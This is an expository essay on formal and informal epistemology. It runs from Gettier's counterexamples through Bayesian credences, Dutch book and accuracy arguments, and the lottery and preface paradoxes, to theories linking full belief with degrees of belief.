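# Formal and Informal Epistemology: Mathematical Models and Thought Experiments in the Study of Rational Belief

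## Two ways of studying rational belief

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief. Its questions include what knowledge is and how it differs from opinion, when evidence justifies a belief, and how people should change their minds when they learn something new. Philosophers have worked on these questions since antiquity, mostly in prose, by proposing definitions and principles and looking for imagined cases in which a definition gives the wrong answer. In the twentieth century, some philosophers and mathematicians took up many of the same questions with mathematical tools, chiefly probability theory and logic. That work is now called formal epistemology, and the older kind is called informal, traditional or mainstream epistemology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015), formal epistemologists share most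 of the traditional questions and add others, for instance about decision-making and the meaning of hypothetical statements.

### Gettier's counterexamples

The most famous piece of informal epistemology runs to three pages. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, examined a definition on which a person knows a proposition exactly when

- the proposition is true,
- she believes it, and
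- she is justified in believing it.

Roderick Chisholm had defended a version that used the phrase "adequate evidence", and A. J. Ayer one that used "the right to be sure". Gettier thought Plato might have been considering something similar in the *Theaetetus*. The words "exactly when" mean that each condition is necessary for knowledge and that the three together are sufficient. Gettier disputed only the claim that they are sufficient.

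He began with two assumptions about justification. First, a person can be justified in believing something false, because good evidence sometimes misleads. Second, if someone is justified in believing P, sees that P entails Q, and accepts Q for that reason, then she is justified in believing Q.

Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He sees that this entails that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and he believes that too. But it is Smith who will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it.

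Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and by the two assumptions he is justified in believing it. But Gettier took it to be clear that Smith does not know it. The coins in Smith's own pocket make the proposition true, and he has never counted those; he arrived at his belief by counting another man's coins. So there could be a justified true belief that is not knowledge. This possibility is enough to refute the definition, even though Smith never existed, because a definition of knowledge has to hold in every possible case.

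Gettier's other case works the same way. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact, Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

A defender of the definition can reject one of the assumptions, but they are hard to give up. If justification guaranteed truth, Smith's evidence about Jones would not justify anything and the case could not arise. But then a company president's word and a careful count of coins would not justify beliefs either, and people would know very little. It is hardly more plausible to deny that justification survives a simple deduction. Alternatively, the defender can dispute the verdict, which most philosophers accept and which experimental philosophers have since tested on people outside the profession.

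Gettier's stories are thought experiments, imagined cases that a philosopher considers to learn about a subject. In the first century BC, Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the supposed edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there is no edge there, and if it bounces back, something beyond must have stopped it. He concluded that space is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) uses this example to show both the appeal of the method and its fallibility, because mathematicians have since described finite spaces that, like a circle, have no edge.

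In *Thought Experiments in Current Metaphilosophical Debates*, Cohnitz and Häggqvist distinguish refutation from other uses of thought experiments, such as illustrating theories and posing puzzles. One can illustrate how Newton's theory of gravity differs from Einstein's by asking what would happen to the Earth if the Sun suddenly exploded. The Earth would leave its orbit at once according to Newton's theory, and about eight minutes later according to Einstein's. The trolley cases of ethics began as a puzzle. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but most would not push a man off a footbridge to save the five, and Judith Jarvis Thomson wanted an explanation of the difference. It matters whether a case is really possible, and whether the verdict on it is correct, only when a philosopher uses the case to refute a theory.

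Cohnitz and Häggqvist discuss a reconstruction of Gettier's reasoning by the philosopher Timothy Williamson that brings out these two points. Its premises are that someone could be related to a proposition as Smith is in the story, and that if someone were, she would have a justified true belief without knowledge. It follows that knowledge and justified true belief are not necessarily the same thing. Critics objected to the second premise because a short story leaves most details open. A real person who fitted the story might also have good reason to distrust her own memory and eyesight, and then her belief would not be justified. The argument is easy to repair, since the refutation needs only one way of filling in the story on which the belief is justified and true but is not knowledge. But the repair shows how much readers assume without saying so when they judge a case, and people who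 prefer models see an advantage here in having to write every assumption down.

### Credences and how to revise them

Smith either believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket or he does not. Formal epistemologists more often start from credences, which are degrees of confidence in a proposition, written as numbers from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 70 per cent likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Bayesian epistemology, the largest school in the field, is named after Thomas Bayes, whose paper on probability appeared in 1763. Most Bayesians accept two core norms.

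Probabilism is the norm that a person's credences should obey the axioms of probability. In words, these are:

- No credence is lower than 0 or higher than 1.
- A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it will not", gets credence 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

The rest of the elementary theory follows from these rules and a definition of conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the share of the A-possibilities in which B is also true. Two of the three even numbers on a die are above 3, so the probability of rolling above 3, given an even roll, is 2/3.

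The axioms imply that if one proposition entails another, a person's credence in the first should not exceed her credence in the second. Smith should therefore be at least as confident that the man who will get the job has ten coins as he is that Jones is that man and has ten coins. This is a close probabilistic analogue of Gettier's assumption about deduction, but his verdict that Smith lacks knowledge has no such analogue. Smith might have a credence of 0.95 in a true proposition whether or not he is right by luck, so the number does not distinguish knowing from being right by accident.

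The other core norm, conditionalization, governs how credences change. When a person learns E and nothing more, her new credence in a hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population have an illness, and that a test comes out positive for 90 per cent of the ill and 9 per cent of the healthy. A woman from this population, who knows nothing else relevant about her health, tests positive and wants to work out how confident she should be that she is ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks conditionalization into three steps: zeroing, rescaling and resetting. She first sets to 0 her credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out. She then multiplies her remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1. Finally, she resets her credence in each proposition, such as the proposition that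 she is ill, to the sum of her new credences in the possibilities where it is true.

| Possibility | Before the result | After zeroing | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive test | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.092 |
| Ill, negative test | 0.0010 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, positive test | 0.0891 | 0.0891 | 0.908 |
| Healthy, negative test | 0.9009 | 0 | 0 |

Her credence that she is ill should rise from 1 per cent to about 9.2 per cent. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 such people, 100 are ill, of whom 90 test positive, and 9,900 are healthy, of whom 891 test positive. So 90 of the 981 positive results come from people who are ill. Many people expect a much higher figure because they focus on the 90 per cent and forget how rare the illness is.

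Before the test, the woman thought "healthy with a positive test" 9.9 times as likely as "ill with a positive test". A positive result fits both possibilities equally well, so it gives her no reason to change that ratio. The rescaling step in conditionalization is justified because it preserves the ratio.

Bayes' theorem packs the calculation into one line. The probability of H given E equals the prior probability of H, multiplied by the probability of E given H and divided by the probability of E:

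p(H | E) = p(H) × p(E | H) / p(E) = 0.01 × 0.90 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

Philosophers of science value the formula because familiar maxims about evidence follow from it. A hypothesis gains more support when it fits the evidence better, and more when the evidence would otherwise be surprising. If the test gave false alarms for only 0.9 per cent of healthy people, a positive result would be rarer and would raise the woman's credence to about 50 per cent. Her prior credence also matters. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.01, a positive result on the original test would raise it to about 91 per cent.

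The prior in the example comes from a statistic, but for most hypotheses no such statistic exists, and the two core norms do not determine which prior to start with. They do not even guarantee ordinary learning from experience. Someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, may become either more or less confident that the next one will be black, depending on her initial credences, without violating either norm. Subjective Bayesians accept this and allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further norms, usually some form of the principle of indifference, on which a person should spread her credence evenly over certain possibilities unless she has a reason not to.

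### Two arguments for probabilism

The older argument that a person's degrees of confidence, or credences, should obey the axioms of probability uses bets. It assumes that someone with credence 0.6 in a proposition will find $0.60 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. These credences violate the axioms because they sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Given these credences, she should be willing to pay $0.60 for a bet on rain and another $0.60 for a bet on no rain, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one of the bets will win, so she gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

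Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Mathematicians have proved that for any credences that violate the axioms there is a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* stresses that the argument also needs the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss against prices that obey the axioms. Without the converse, obeying the axioms might bring no advantage. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955.

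The mathematics is secure, but the step from a possible loss to irrationality is open to doubt. The woman can refuse to bet, perhaps because she hates gambling, and then her credences cost her nothing. Alan Hájek pointed out that they could even make her money. If someone *bought* both bets from her at the prices she considers fair, she would collect $1.20, pay out $1 and gain 20 cents for certain. Hájek called this a Czech book, and asked why possible sure losses should count against her credences when possible sure gains do not count in their favour. He proposed assuming that people accept bets that look favourable to them as well as bets that look exactly fair. A person with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both bets at $0.60 each and make the same sure gain, but only the incoherent person would face a sure loss.

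A more basic complaint is that losing money is a practical misfortune, whereas a reason to think someone's opinions are defective *as opinions* should concern their relation to the truth. Some Bayesians reply that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency, since the woman values the same guaranteed dollar at $1 or $1.20 depending on how it is described. Others have looked for an argument that doesn't involve money.

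They found one in accuracy. They score a credence by squaring its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If it rains, the woman's credence of 0.6 in rain misses by 0.4 and her credence of 0.6 in no rain misses by 0.6. The squares are 0.16 and 0.36, so her total penalty is 0.52. If it stays dry, the two squares swap and the total is the same. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. So the woman can see in advance that another pair of credences is closer to the truth than hers, whether or not it rains.

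A graph with credence in rain on one axis and credence in no rain on the other shows why this happens. The pairs that obey the axioms lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends represent rain and no rain. The woman's credences are off the line, at (0.6, 0.6). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), reduces her squared distance from each end by 0.02. The general theorem, which grew out of work by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage in the 1970s, is that every set of credences that violates the axioms has a rival that obeys them and is more accurate however the world turns out, while no set that obeys them has such a rival. In 1998 James Joyce developed this idea into a philosophical argument for probabilism.

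If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the woman's total would be 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as for credences of 0.5 and 0.5, and the argument would fail. Its defenders therefore have to show that plain distance is a bad measure of inaccuracy. They argue mainly that it rewards overconfidence. A person with credence 0.7 in rain would expect a smaller penalty from jumping to 1 than from staying at 0.7. Squared error does not have this defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the theorem for every continuous measure that is strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects them to be less inaccurate than any alternative.

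Graham Oddie objects to these measures with the example of someone wondering how many stars are on the flag of Suriname, which has one. She is certain there are two, while her friend splits his credence evenly between two and three. Both give the truth no credence, but her error seems smaller, because two is closer to one than three is. Yet squared error gives her the larger penalty, 2 against his 1.5. If closeness to the truth in this sense is part of what makes an opinion good, then the usual measures leave something out, and the argument for probabilism needs a defence of leaving it out. The theorem cannot supply that defence, which is a matter for informal philosophy.

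### How the styles grew apart

The idea that probability measures a person's confidence took its modern form between the world wars, outside mainstream epistemology. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote *Truth and probability* in 1926, and it was published after his death (Ramsey, 1931). He proposed to measure degrees of belief by the odds a person will accept, and derived the laws of probability from axioms about rational preference. He mentioned only in passing that a bettor could guarantee a profit against anyone who broke those laws. The Italian mathematician de Finetti made this betting argument central in 1937 and gave the field the term "coherent" for credences that no set of bets can exploit.

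Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, instead looked for a logic of evidence. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he tried to make the support that evidence lends to a hypothesis as objective as the validity of a proof. Within two years he had described a continuum of inductive methods that differ in how quickly they adjust to experience, and philosophers have been less hopeful since then of singling out one of them. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka did not use probability. His *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded modern epistemic logic, in which a person knows whatever holds in every possibility that her information leaves open. A card player who sees only that her opponent's card is red knows that it is not a spade, but not that it is a heart, because her information leaves open both hearts and diamonds. Hintikka's book came out a year before Gettier's article,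 but his logic does not represent justification separately, and fifty years passed before Williamson built Gettier cases into models of this kind.

Through the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers used probability mainly in the philosophy of science. The French philosopher Jean Nicod proposed the natural principle that instances of a generalisation support it, so each black raven supports "all ravens are black". Carl Hempel noticed that this has an odd result. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A red shirt is an instance of the second claim, so it should also support the first. Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum answered in 1940 that it does, but too little to notice, because there are so many non-black things and so few of them could have been ravens.

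The British statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that Nicod's principle is false. In his example, there are only two possible worlds. One contains 100 ravens, all black, and a million other things. The other contains 1,000 ravens, all but one of them black, and a million other things. Someone who thinks the two equally likely picks an object at random and finds a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world as in the first, so her credence that all ravens are black should fall from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. Like Gettier's case, Good's is a thought experiment, but its verdict comes from a calculation, and anyone who rejects the verdict has to say which number is wrong.

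Meanwhile, mainstream epistemologists tried to repair the definition of knowledge that Gettier had refuted. Alvin Goldman suggested in 1967 that, for ordinary factual knowledge, the fact must be a cause of the belief. Smith's belief fails this test because his own coins played no part in producing it. In 1976 Goldman published a counterexample to his own proposal. A man drives through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts, happens to look at the one real barn, and thinks "that's a barn". The barn causes his belief, but many people deny that he knows, since he would have thought the same in front of any of the fakes. Much of the later work followed this pattern of proposal, counterexample and amended proposal. It dealt with knowledge, justification and full belief (the all-or-nothing attitude of taking something to be true) and made little use of numbers. Hájek and Lin, in *A Tale of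 Two Epistemologies?*, remark that the two traditions "share a word" but can seem hardly to share a subject matter, because their central concepts, concerns and characteristic arguments are so different.

Formal epistemology began to organise as a field in the early 2000s. PhilPeople's *Branden Fitelson* lists the American philosopher as a co-founder of the Formal Epistemology Workshop, which first met in Berkeley from 21 to 23 May 2004. The workshop's *FEW 2004 Schedule* (2004) lists a keynote by Patrick Suppes and papers by Clark Glymour and Elliott Sober, all philosophers of science, and a tutorial by Joyce on the accuracy of partial beliefs. The workshop regularly included tutorials aimed especially at graduate students, as ILLC's *Third Annual Austin-Berkeley-CMU Formal Epistemology Workshop* shows for 2006. In 2013 the workshop held its tenth meeting in the same New Jersey hotel as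 the tenth Rutgers Epistemology Conference, a gathering of mainstream epistemologists. The two conferences ran back to back, with one "bridge" session scheduled between them.

Bayesian epistemology dominates the field, but formal epistemology has always included other areas. Carnegie Mellon University's *Center for Formal Epistemology* lists epistemic logic, causation, game theory, formal learning theory, social epistemology and belief revision among its areas. Belief revision deals with changes in full belief and uses no numbers. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave this theory its standard form in 1985. One of their rules is that a person who learns something consistent with everything she already believes should not give up any of those beliefs. Suppose someone believes that a shop is open, and nothing she believes rules out an open shop with its lights off. She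 then sees that the lights are off. Under the 1985 rule she should still believe that the shop is open, but under conditionalization her confidence should drop, perhaps a lot, because dark windows are more common in closed shops.

Other formal epistemologists write computer simulations, particularly to study groups. In a model that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, each simulated agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly moves to the average of all opinions within a set distance of its own. The whole population converges on one opinion if that distance is large enough, but splits into camps that no longer influence one another if it is small. The agents do not have credences in the Bayesian sense and do not conditionalize.

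## The lottery and the preface: belief and degree of belief

The rule for revising full beliefs conflicts with the rule for revising credences in the dark shop case. Judging between them requires an account of how full belief relates to credence. Most people seem to have both attitudes.

The simplest account is the Lockean thesis, on which a person should fully believe a proposition exactly when her credence in it reaches some threshold. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, credit the idea to John Locke, who took belief to be a sufficiently high degree of confidence. The epistemologist Richard Foley later developed and named the thesis. The threshold is presumably below 1, because people are completely certain of very little of what they believe.

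### Two paradoxes

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the best-known problem for the Lockean thesis in 1961. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. A woman who knows this has a credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose, so she should believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. She is also certain that one ticket will win, so she believes that too.

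The trouble comes from conjunction closure, the principle that someone who rationally believes A and rationally believes B may rationally believe A-and-B. By this principle she may rationally believe that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, then that tickets 1, 2 and 3 will all lose, and after 999 steps that every ticket will lose. She also believes that some ticket will win, so by the same principle she may rationally believe a contradiction.

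Raising the threshold does not help, because a larger lottery brings the problem back. If the threshold is t, any lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets is large enough. With a threshold of 0.999999, that means just over a million tickets. So a philosopher has to reject at least one of these claims:

- People should believe whatever reaches a certain threshold below 1.
- Rational belief obeys conjunction closure.
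- Nobody should believe a contradiction.

David Makinson described a similar problem in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each of them. But she knows that careful authors make mistakes, and she admits in the preface that the book probably contains some. Suppose the book makes 200 independent claims and her credence in each is 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^200, or about 0.13, yet by closure she may believe that the book is free of errors. If the book had 459 claims or more, her credence that it contains an error would reach 0.99. The Lockean thesis would then require her to believe every claim and also to believe that at least one is false.

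Some philosophers deny that a person should believe that her lottery ticket will lose. It is much harder to deny that an author should believe what she has carefully checked. Littlejohn, in *Who Cares What You Accurately Believe?*, gives a version of the preface case in which the error is less open to doubt. Someone memorises a phone book and reasonably believes each entry. He then finds a torn errata slip which shows that one entry is wrong, but the piece identifying it is missing. He has good evidence for every entry and good evidence that they are not all correct.

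John Pollock thought that the lottery and the preface needed different treatment. If one lottery ticket loses, every other ticket becomes slightly more likely to win, whereas the claims in the author's book do not affect one another. He blamed the lottery paradox on this dependence between tickets. Kyburg replied in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, a 1997 conference paper, that the tickets in many real state and provincial lotteries are independent, and that the paradox arises for them too.

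### Giving up closure, or giving up full belief

Kyburg gave up closure. He held that it is never reasonable to believe a single self-contradictory statement, such as "it is raining and it is not raining", because its probability is 0 and so falls below any threshold. But it may be reasonable to hold a set of beliefs that cannot all be true, or that almost certainly are not all true. Kyburg's example is scientific measurement. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a measurement has a 99.7 per cent chance of falling within three standard deviations of the true value. Among a thousand independent measurements, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one falls outside that range. A scientist usually cannot tell which one to reject, and it would be silly to reject them all.

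People who follow Kyburg can still use logic. Whatever follows from a single belief is at least as probable as that belief, so it reaches the threshold too. When a conclusion depends on several premises, the probability that at least one of them is false is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being false. So if every premise has a probability of at least 0.99, a conclusion from two of them has a probability of at least 0.98, and a conclusion from ten at least 0.90. Deriving a contradiction would take at least 100 such premises.

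This describes the author's situation well. She can safely combine a few of her claims, but she should not conclude that the whole book has no errors. On this view, however, someone may believe every premise of a long argument, see that the conclusion follows, and still have no right to believe it. Many epistemologists reject this consequence because they think a person's beliefs should form one picture of the world. Easwaran's survey *Formal Epistemology* (2015) describes the alternative as many overlapping pictures that cannot all be reconciled.

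Hájek and Lin mention two other complaints about thresholds. Any particular number seems arbitrary, and there hardly seems to be a difference in kind between a credence of 0.899 and one of 0.901. Kyburg's partial answer was that the right threshold depends on the decisions a person faces. If the ratio of costs to benefits in those decisions always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a credence of 0.75 leads her to the same choices as a credence of 1, so she can treat the proposition as true and skip the calculation. For a later decision at odds of 100 to 1, she needs a higher threshold.

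Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, gave up the notion of full belief. He was inclined to think that Ramsey had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" and used it to build a better theory, in which belief comes only in degrees. On this view, the woman with the lottery ticket has a credence of 0.999 that each ticket will lose and a credence of 1 that one will win. The author of the preface has a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.13 in all of them together. These credences obey the axioms of probability, so on Jeffrey's view neither case is paradoxical.

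But it is hard to do without full belief. Hájek and Lin point out that Jeffrey's own phrase "I am inclined to think" sounds like a report of an ordinary belief. People also give reasons, make plans and write books by stating things outright, and Jeffrey would have to explain all this in terms of credences. Many Bayesians do not try, because they consider the question of what to believe outright secondary.

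Other philosophers have kept both full belief and closure and added a condition to the threshold. Keith Lehrer proposed that a person should believe a highly probable proposition only if it is more probable than every competitor. In a fair lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" is no more probable than "ticket 2 will lose", so she should believe neither. Kyburg replied with a lottery in which every ticket has a slightly different chance. The woman may believe that the least likely ticket will lose. Having ruled out that ticket, she may believe the same of the next one, and so on until a single ticket remains. She then believes that this ticket will win, although its chance may be barely more than one in a thousand.

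Igor Douven and Timothy Williamson proved that repairs of this kind cannot work if they are purely formal, meaning roughly that they refer only to probabilities and logical relations. The tickets in a fair lottery are all alike in these respects. Suppose a formal condition permits the woman to believe some proposition about the result that she is not certain of. That proposition rules out at least one ticket. Since the tickets are alike, the condition must also permit her to believe the matching propositions that rule out each of the others. By closure she may believe all of these together, which implies that no ticket will win.

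So a formal condition that preserves closure must leave her with only those beliefs about the lottery that she is certain of. Easwaran thinks philosophers have somewhat exaggerated the importance of this result. It applies when a finite number of possibilities are equally or almost equally probable, and most situations may not be like that. A theory that permits no interesting beliefs about fair lotteries could still permit plenty about other things.

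### Beliefs that survive new information

The Austrian philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has developed a theory of this sort, called the stability theory of belief. Its central condition is that a person's credence in what she believes should stay high whatever she learns, as long as the new information does not rule the belief out. In symbols, a proposition A is stable if

p(A | B) > r

for every B that is consistent with A and has a probability above 0. The number r must be at least 1/2. A rational person's beliefs are then everything that follows from some stable proposition. This guarantees closure, because if A entails two propositions it also entails their conjunction.

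Suppose a teacher knows that one of three children broke a window, and her credences are 0.7 for Ann, 0.2 for Ben and 0.1 for Carl. When r is 1/2, a proposition is stable if each possibility it includes is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes, taken together. "Ann did it" is stable because 0.7 is greater than 0.3. The teacher may therefore believe that Ann did it and whatever follows from that, such as that Carl did not. These are exactly the propositions in which her credence is at least 0.7, so she also satisfies the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.7.

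In the lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" fails the condition. If the woman learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, her credence that ticket 1 would lose would fall from 0.999 to 0.5. Every proposition that rules out a ticket fails for a similar reason. She should believe only that one of the 1,000 tickets will win, and no contradiction follows.

Leitgeb gives up the idea that one fixed threshold suits everyone. The teacher's threshold of 0.7 depends on her credences and on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she starts to wonder which of ten stones the child threw, and thinks each equally likely if it was Ann. "Ann did it" now covers ten possibilities with a credence of 0.07 each, which is less than her 0.3 credence that someone else did it. Her belief is no longer stable, although she has learned nothing new about Ann.

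The author of the book is in a worse position. If she distinguishes every combination of true and false claims, she may not believe even her first claim, because her credence in it would drop from 0.99 to 0.5 if she learned that exactly one of the first two was true. With r at 1/2, the strongest thing she may believe is that the 200 claims are not all false. She can avoid this by asking about one claim at a time, since 0.99 is much greater than 0.01. But closure would then apply only to beliefs that answer the same question, and each of her 200 beliefs answers a different question.

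### Three tickets and a change of mind

A theory of belief that is satisfactory at one time can still fail when a person learns something. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, showed this using a lottery whose three tickets have unequal chances. In their example, a person believes every proposition with a probability of at least 3/4, and everything that follows from those propositions together.

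| | Ticket 1 wins | Ticket 2 wins | Ticket 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After the organisers withdraw ticket 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

At first, tickets 2 and 3 each have a probability of exactly 3/4 of losing. The person believes that both will lose and concludes that ticket 1 will win. Then she learns that the organisers have withdrawn ticket 3. Conditionalization keeps the odds between the other two tickets at 2 to 1, so the probability that ticket 1 will win rises to 2/3. This is still below the threshold, and she can no longer infer that ticket 1 will win from her other beliefs, because the probability that ticket 2 will lose has dropped to 2/3. She should therefore stop believing that ticket 1 will win, even though this has become more probable.

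The information did not surprise her, since she already believed that ticket 3 would lose. A higher threshold helps with the ordinary lottery paradox when the number of tickets is fixed, but it would not help here. If the threshold is 0.99 and the chances are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, withdrawing ticket 3 raises ticket 1's chance to 0.98/0.99, or about 0.9899, which is still below the threshold. The same happens with any threshold t below 1 if tickets 2 and 3 each have a chance of 1 − t.

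One might set a higher threshold for either-or claims than for claims about a particular winner. Suppose the thresholds are 0.85 and 0.75 respectively, and the three tickets' chances of winning are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. "Ticket 2 will lose" means that ticket 1 or ticket 3 will win, which has a probability of 0.8, so the person does not believe it. If she learned that ticket 3 had lost, the probability that ticket 1 had won would be about 0.78, and she would conclude that ticket 2 had lost. She would conclude the same if she learned that ticket 3 had won. So she would believe it whatever she learned about ticket 3, but the thresholds do not allow her to believe it beforehand. Lin and Kelly proved that no choice of separate thresholds avoids both this problem and the earlier one.

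They wanted beliefs that a person could reason with directly, without going back to the probabilities every time. This requires that she reach the same result whether she conditionalizes her credences on new information and then works out what to believe, or works out what to believe first and then revises those beliefs on the information. If the results always agree, her beliefs *track* conditionalization.

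Lin and Kelly then proved that this is impossible for someone who revises her beliefs by the standard theory of 1985, on which she keeps all her beliefs when she learns something consistent with them. Their theorem assumes that the question has at least three possible answers and that the way of choosing beliefs is sensible, which mainly means that it never leads to a contradiction and is neither extremely cautious nor extremely bold. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) points out that the stability theory also fails to track conditionalization. Suppose the teacher's credences are 0.45 for Ann, 0.35 for Ben and 0.20 for Carl. Her strongest stable belief is that it was Ann or Ben. She then learns that it was not Carl, which she already believed, so under the standard theory her beliefs don't change. But if she conditionalizes, her credence in Ann's guilt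 rises to 0.56, and "Ann did it" becomes stable.

To show that the standard rule is wrong anyway, Lin and Kelly used a later version of Gettier's Ford case. It involves two friends, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot shows his car keys and driving licence. Suppose this leads to credences of 0.80 that Nogot owns a Ford, 0.11 that Havit does and 0.09 that neither does, and that the strongest resulting belief is that one of them owns a Ford. We then learn that Nogot was pretending and owns no Ford. This is consistent with the belief, so the standard rule would preserve it. But the main reason for the belief has gone, and since the credences are now 0.55 for Havit and 0.45 for neither, most people would suspend judgement.

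Under Lin and Kelly's own rule, adapted from Isaac Levi, a person rules out any answer that is much less probable than the most probable one, for instance less than one-eighth as probable, and believes that the truth lies among the rest. In the Ford case she rules out "nobody" until she learns that Nogot doesn't own a Ford. The rule depends only on the odds between answers, and conditionalization doesn't change the odds between answers that the new information leaves open, so the rule can track conditionalization.

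But a rule based only on odds can recommend very improbable beliefs. This is the main objection in *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023), which gives a case where the belief has a probability of only 0.1. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.1 and each of its 900 rivals has a probability of 0.001. The first answer is a hundred times as probable as any rival, so a person following the rule would rule out all 900 and believe the first. A defender can ask a coarser question, such as whether the first answer is right or wrong, but then the beliefs again depend on how one divides the possibilities. Lin and Kelly keep closure and tracking but give up the connection between belief and high probability.

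### A threshold from the value of being right

The Lockean thesis has a more positive argument in its favour, which extends the accuracy argument for probabilism to full belief. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives a version of it. Suppose that a true belief earns R points, a false belief costs W points, and having no belief scores 0. If a person's credence in a proposition is c, the score that she expects from believing it is

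c × R − (1 − c) × W.

This is positive exactly when c is greater than W/(R + W). So to be as accurate as possible, she should believe every proposition with a credence above that number and none with a credence below it.

If a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 2/3. A threshold of 0.99 means that an error is 99 times as bad. William James observed in 1896 that seeking the truth and avoiding error are different aims, and the formula expresses the balance between them as a number. Dorst argues that W must be greater than R. Otherwise, someone about to toss a fair coin could gain, or at least lose nothing, by believing that it will land heads and also believing that it will land tails.

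The threshold formula comes from Kenny Easwaran. He and Branden Fitelson had also used the accuracy of full beliefs to argue that rational beliefs need not all be consistent with one another. In the lottery, for example, suppose a true belief scores 1 point and a false one scores −99. If the woman believes of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose, 999 beliefs are true and one is false, so she scores 999 − 99 = 900 points whichever ticket wins. If she suspends judgement about every ticket, she scores 0, so she knows in advance that the inconsistent set of beliefs will do better.

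Someone who insists on closure can reject this. Carl Hempel, Levi and Patrick Maher also asked what a person should believe if she values truth and wants to avoid error, but they allowed only sets of beliefs that obey closure. Dorst points out that only this restriction kept them from arriving at the Lockean thesis, and he objects that nothing about accuracy justifies it. He also extends his result to scores in which the value of one belief depends on the others, though he still assumes that no set of beliefs is excluded. The argument shows that closure does not come from the aim of having true beliefs. It does not refute philosophers who think that beliefs should fit together because people use them jointly as premises, but they need a different defence of closure.

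R and W could also vary from one question to another. Suppose that Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people have one each. Asked who will win, Dorst would answer "I think Steve will win", although he thinks Steve is more likely to lose than to win. If a single rival held the other 520 tickets, he would name the rival. Dorst's explanation is that asking "who will win?" lowers the penalty for a wrong answer. When W drops from 2 to about 0.92, with R still at 1, the threshold falls just below 0.48 and he can believe that Steve will win. This explains how people talk, but it also makes belief compatible with a credence below one half.

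### Which attitude is basic?

The accuracy argument suggests that a person's credences, together with the value she places on truth and error, settle what she should believe. Some philosophers go further and claim that belief is nothing more than a kind of credence. Jackson (2019), in *Belief and Credence*, distinguishes this credence-first view from two others. On the belief-first view, a credence is a kind of belief, for instance a belief about probabilities. On the dualist view, which she defends, neither attitude reduces to the other. (All three assume that people have credences at all, which some philosophers deny.)

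The main attraction of the credence-first view is its simplicity. Bayesians already use credences to explain how people act and learn, so if high credence is enough for belief, there is no need for a second attitude. Dorst supports the view with evidence from English, taken partly from John Hawthorne and colleagues. It sounds absurd to say "the dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is", and equally odd to say that Tim thinks the dog is outside but doesn't believe it. Together, these examples suggest that finding something probable involves believing it. People also say "I think it will" about rain after hearing that the chance is 70 per cent.

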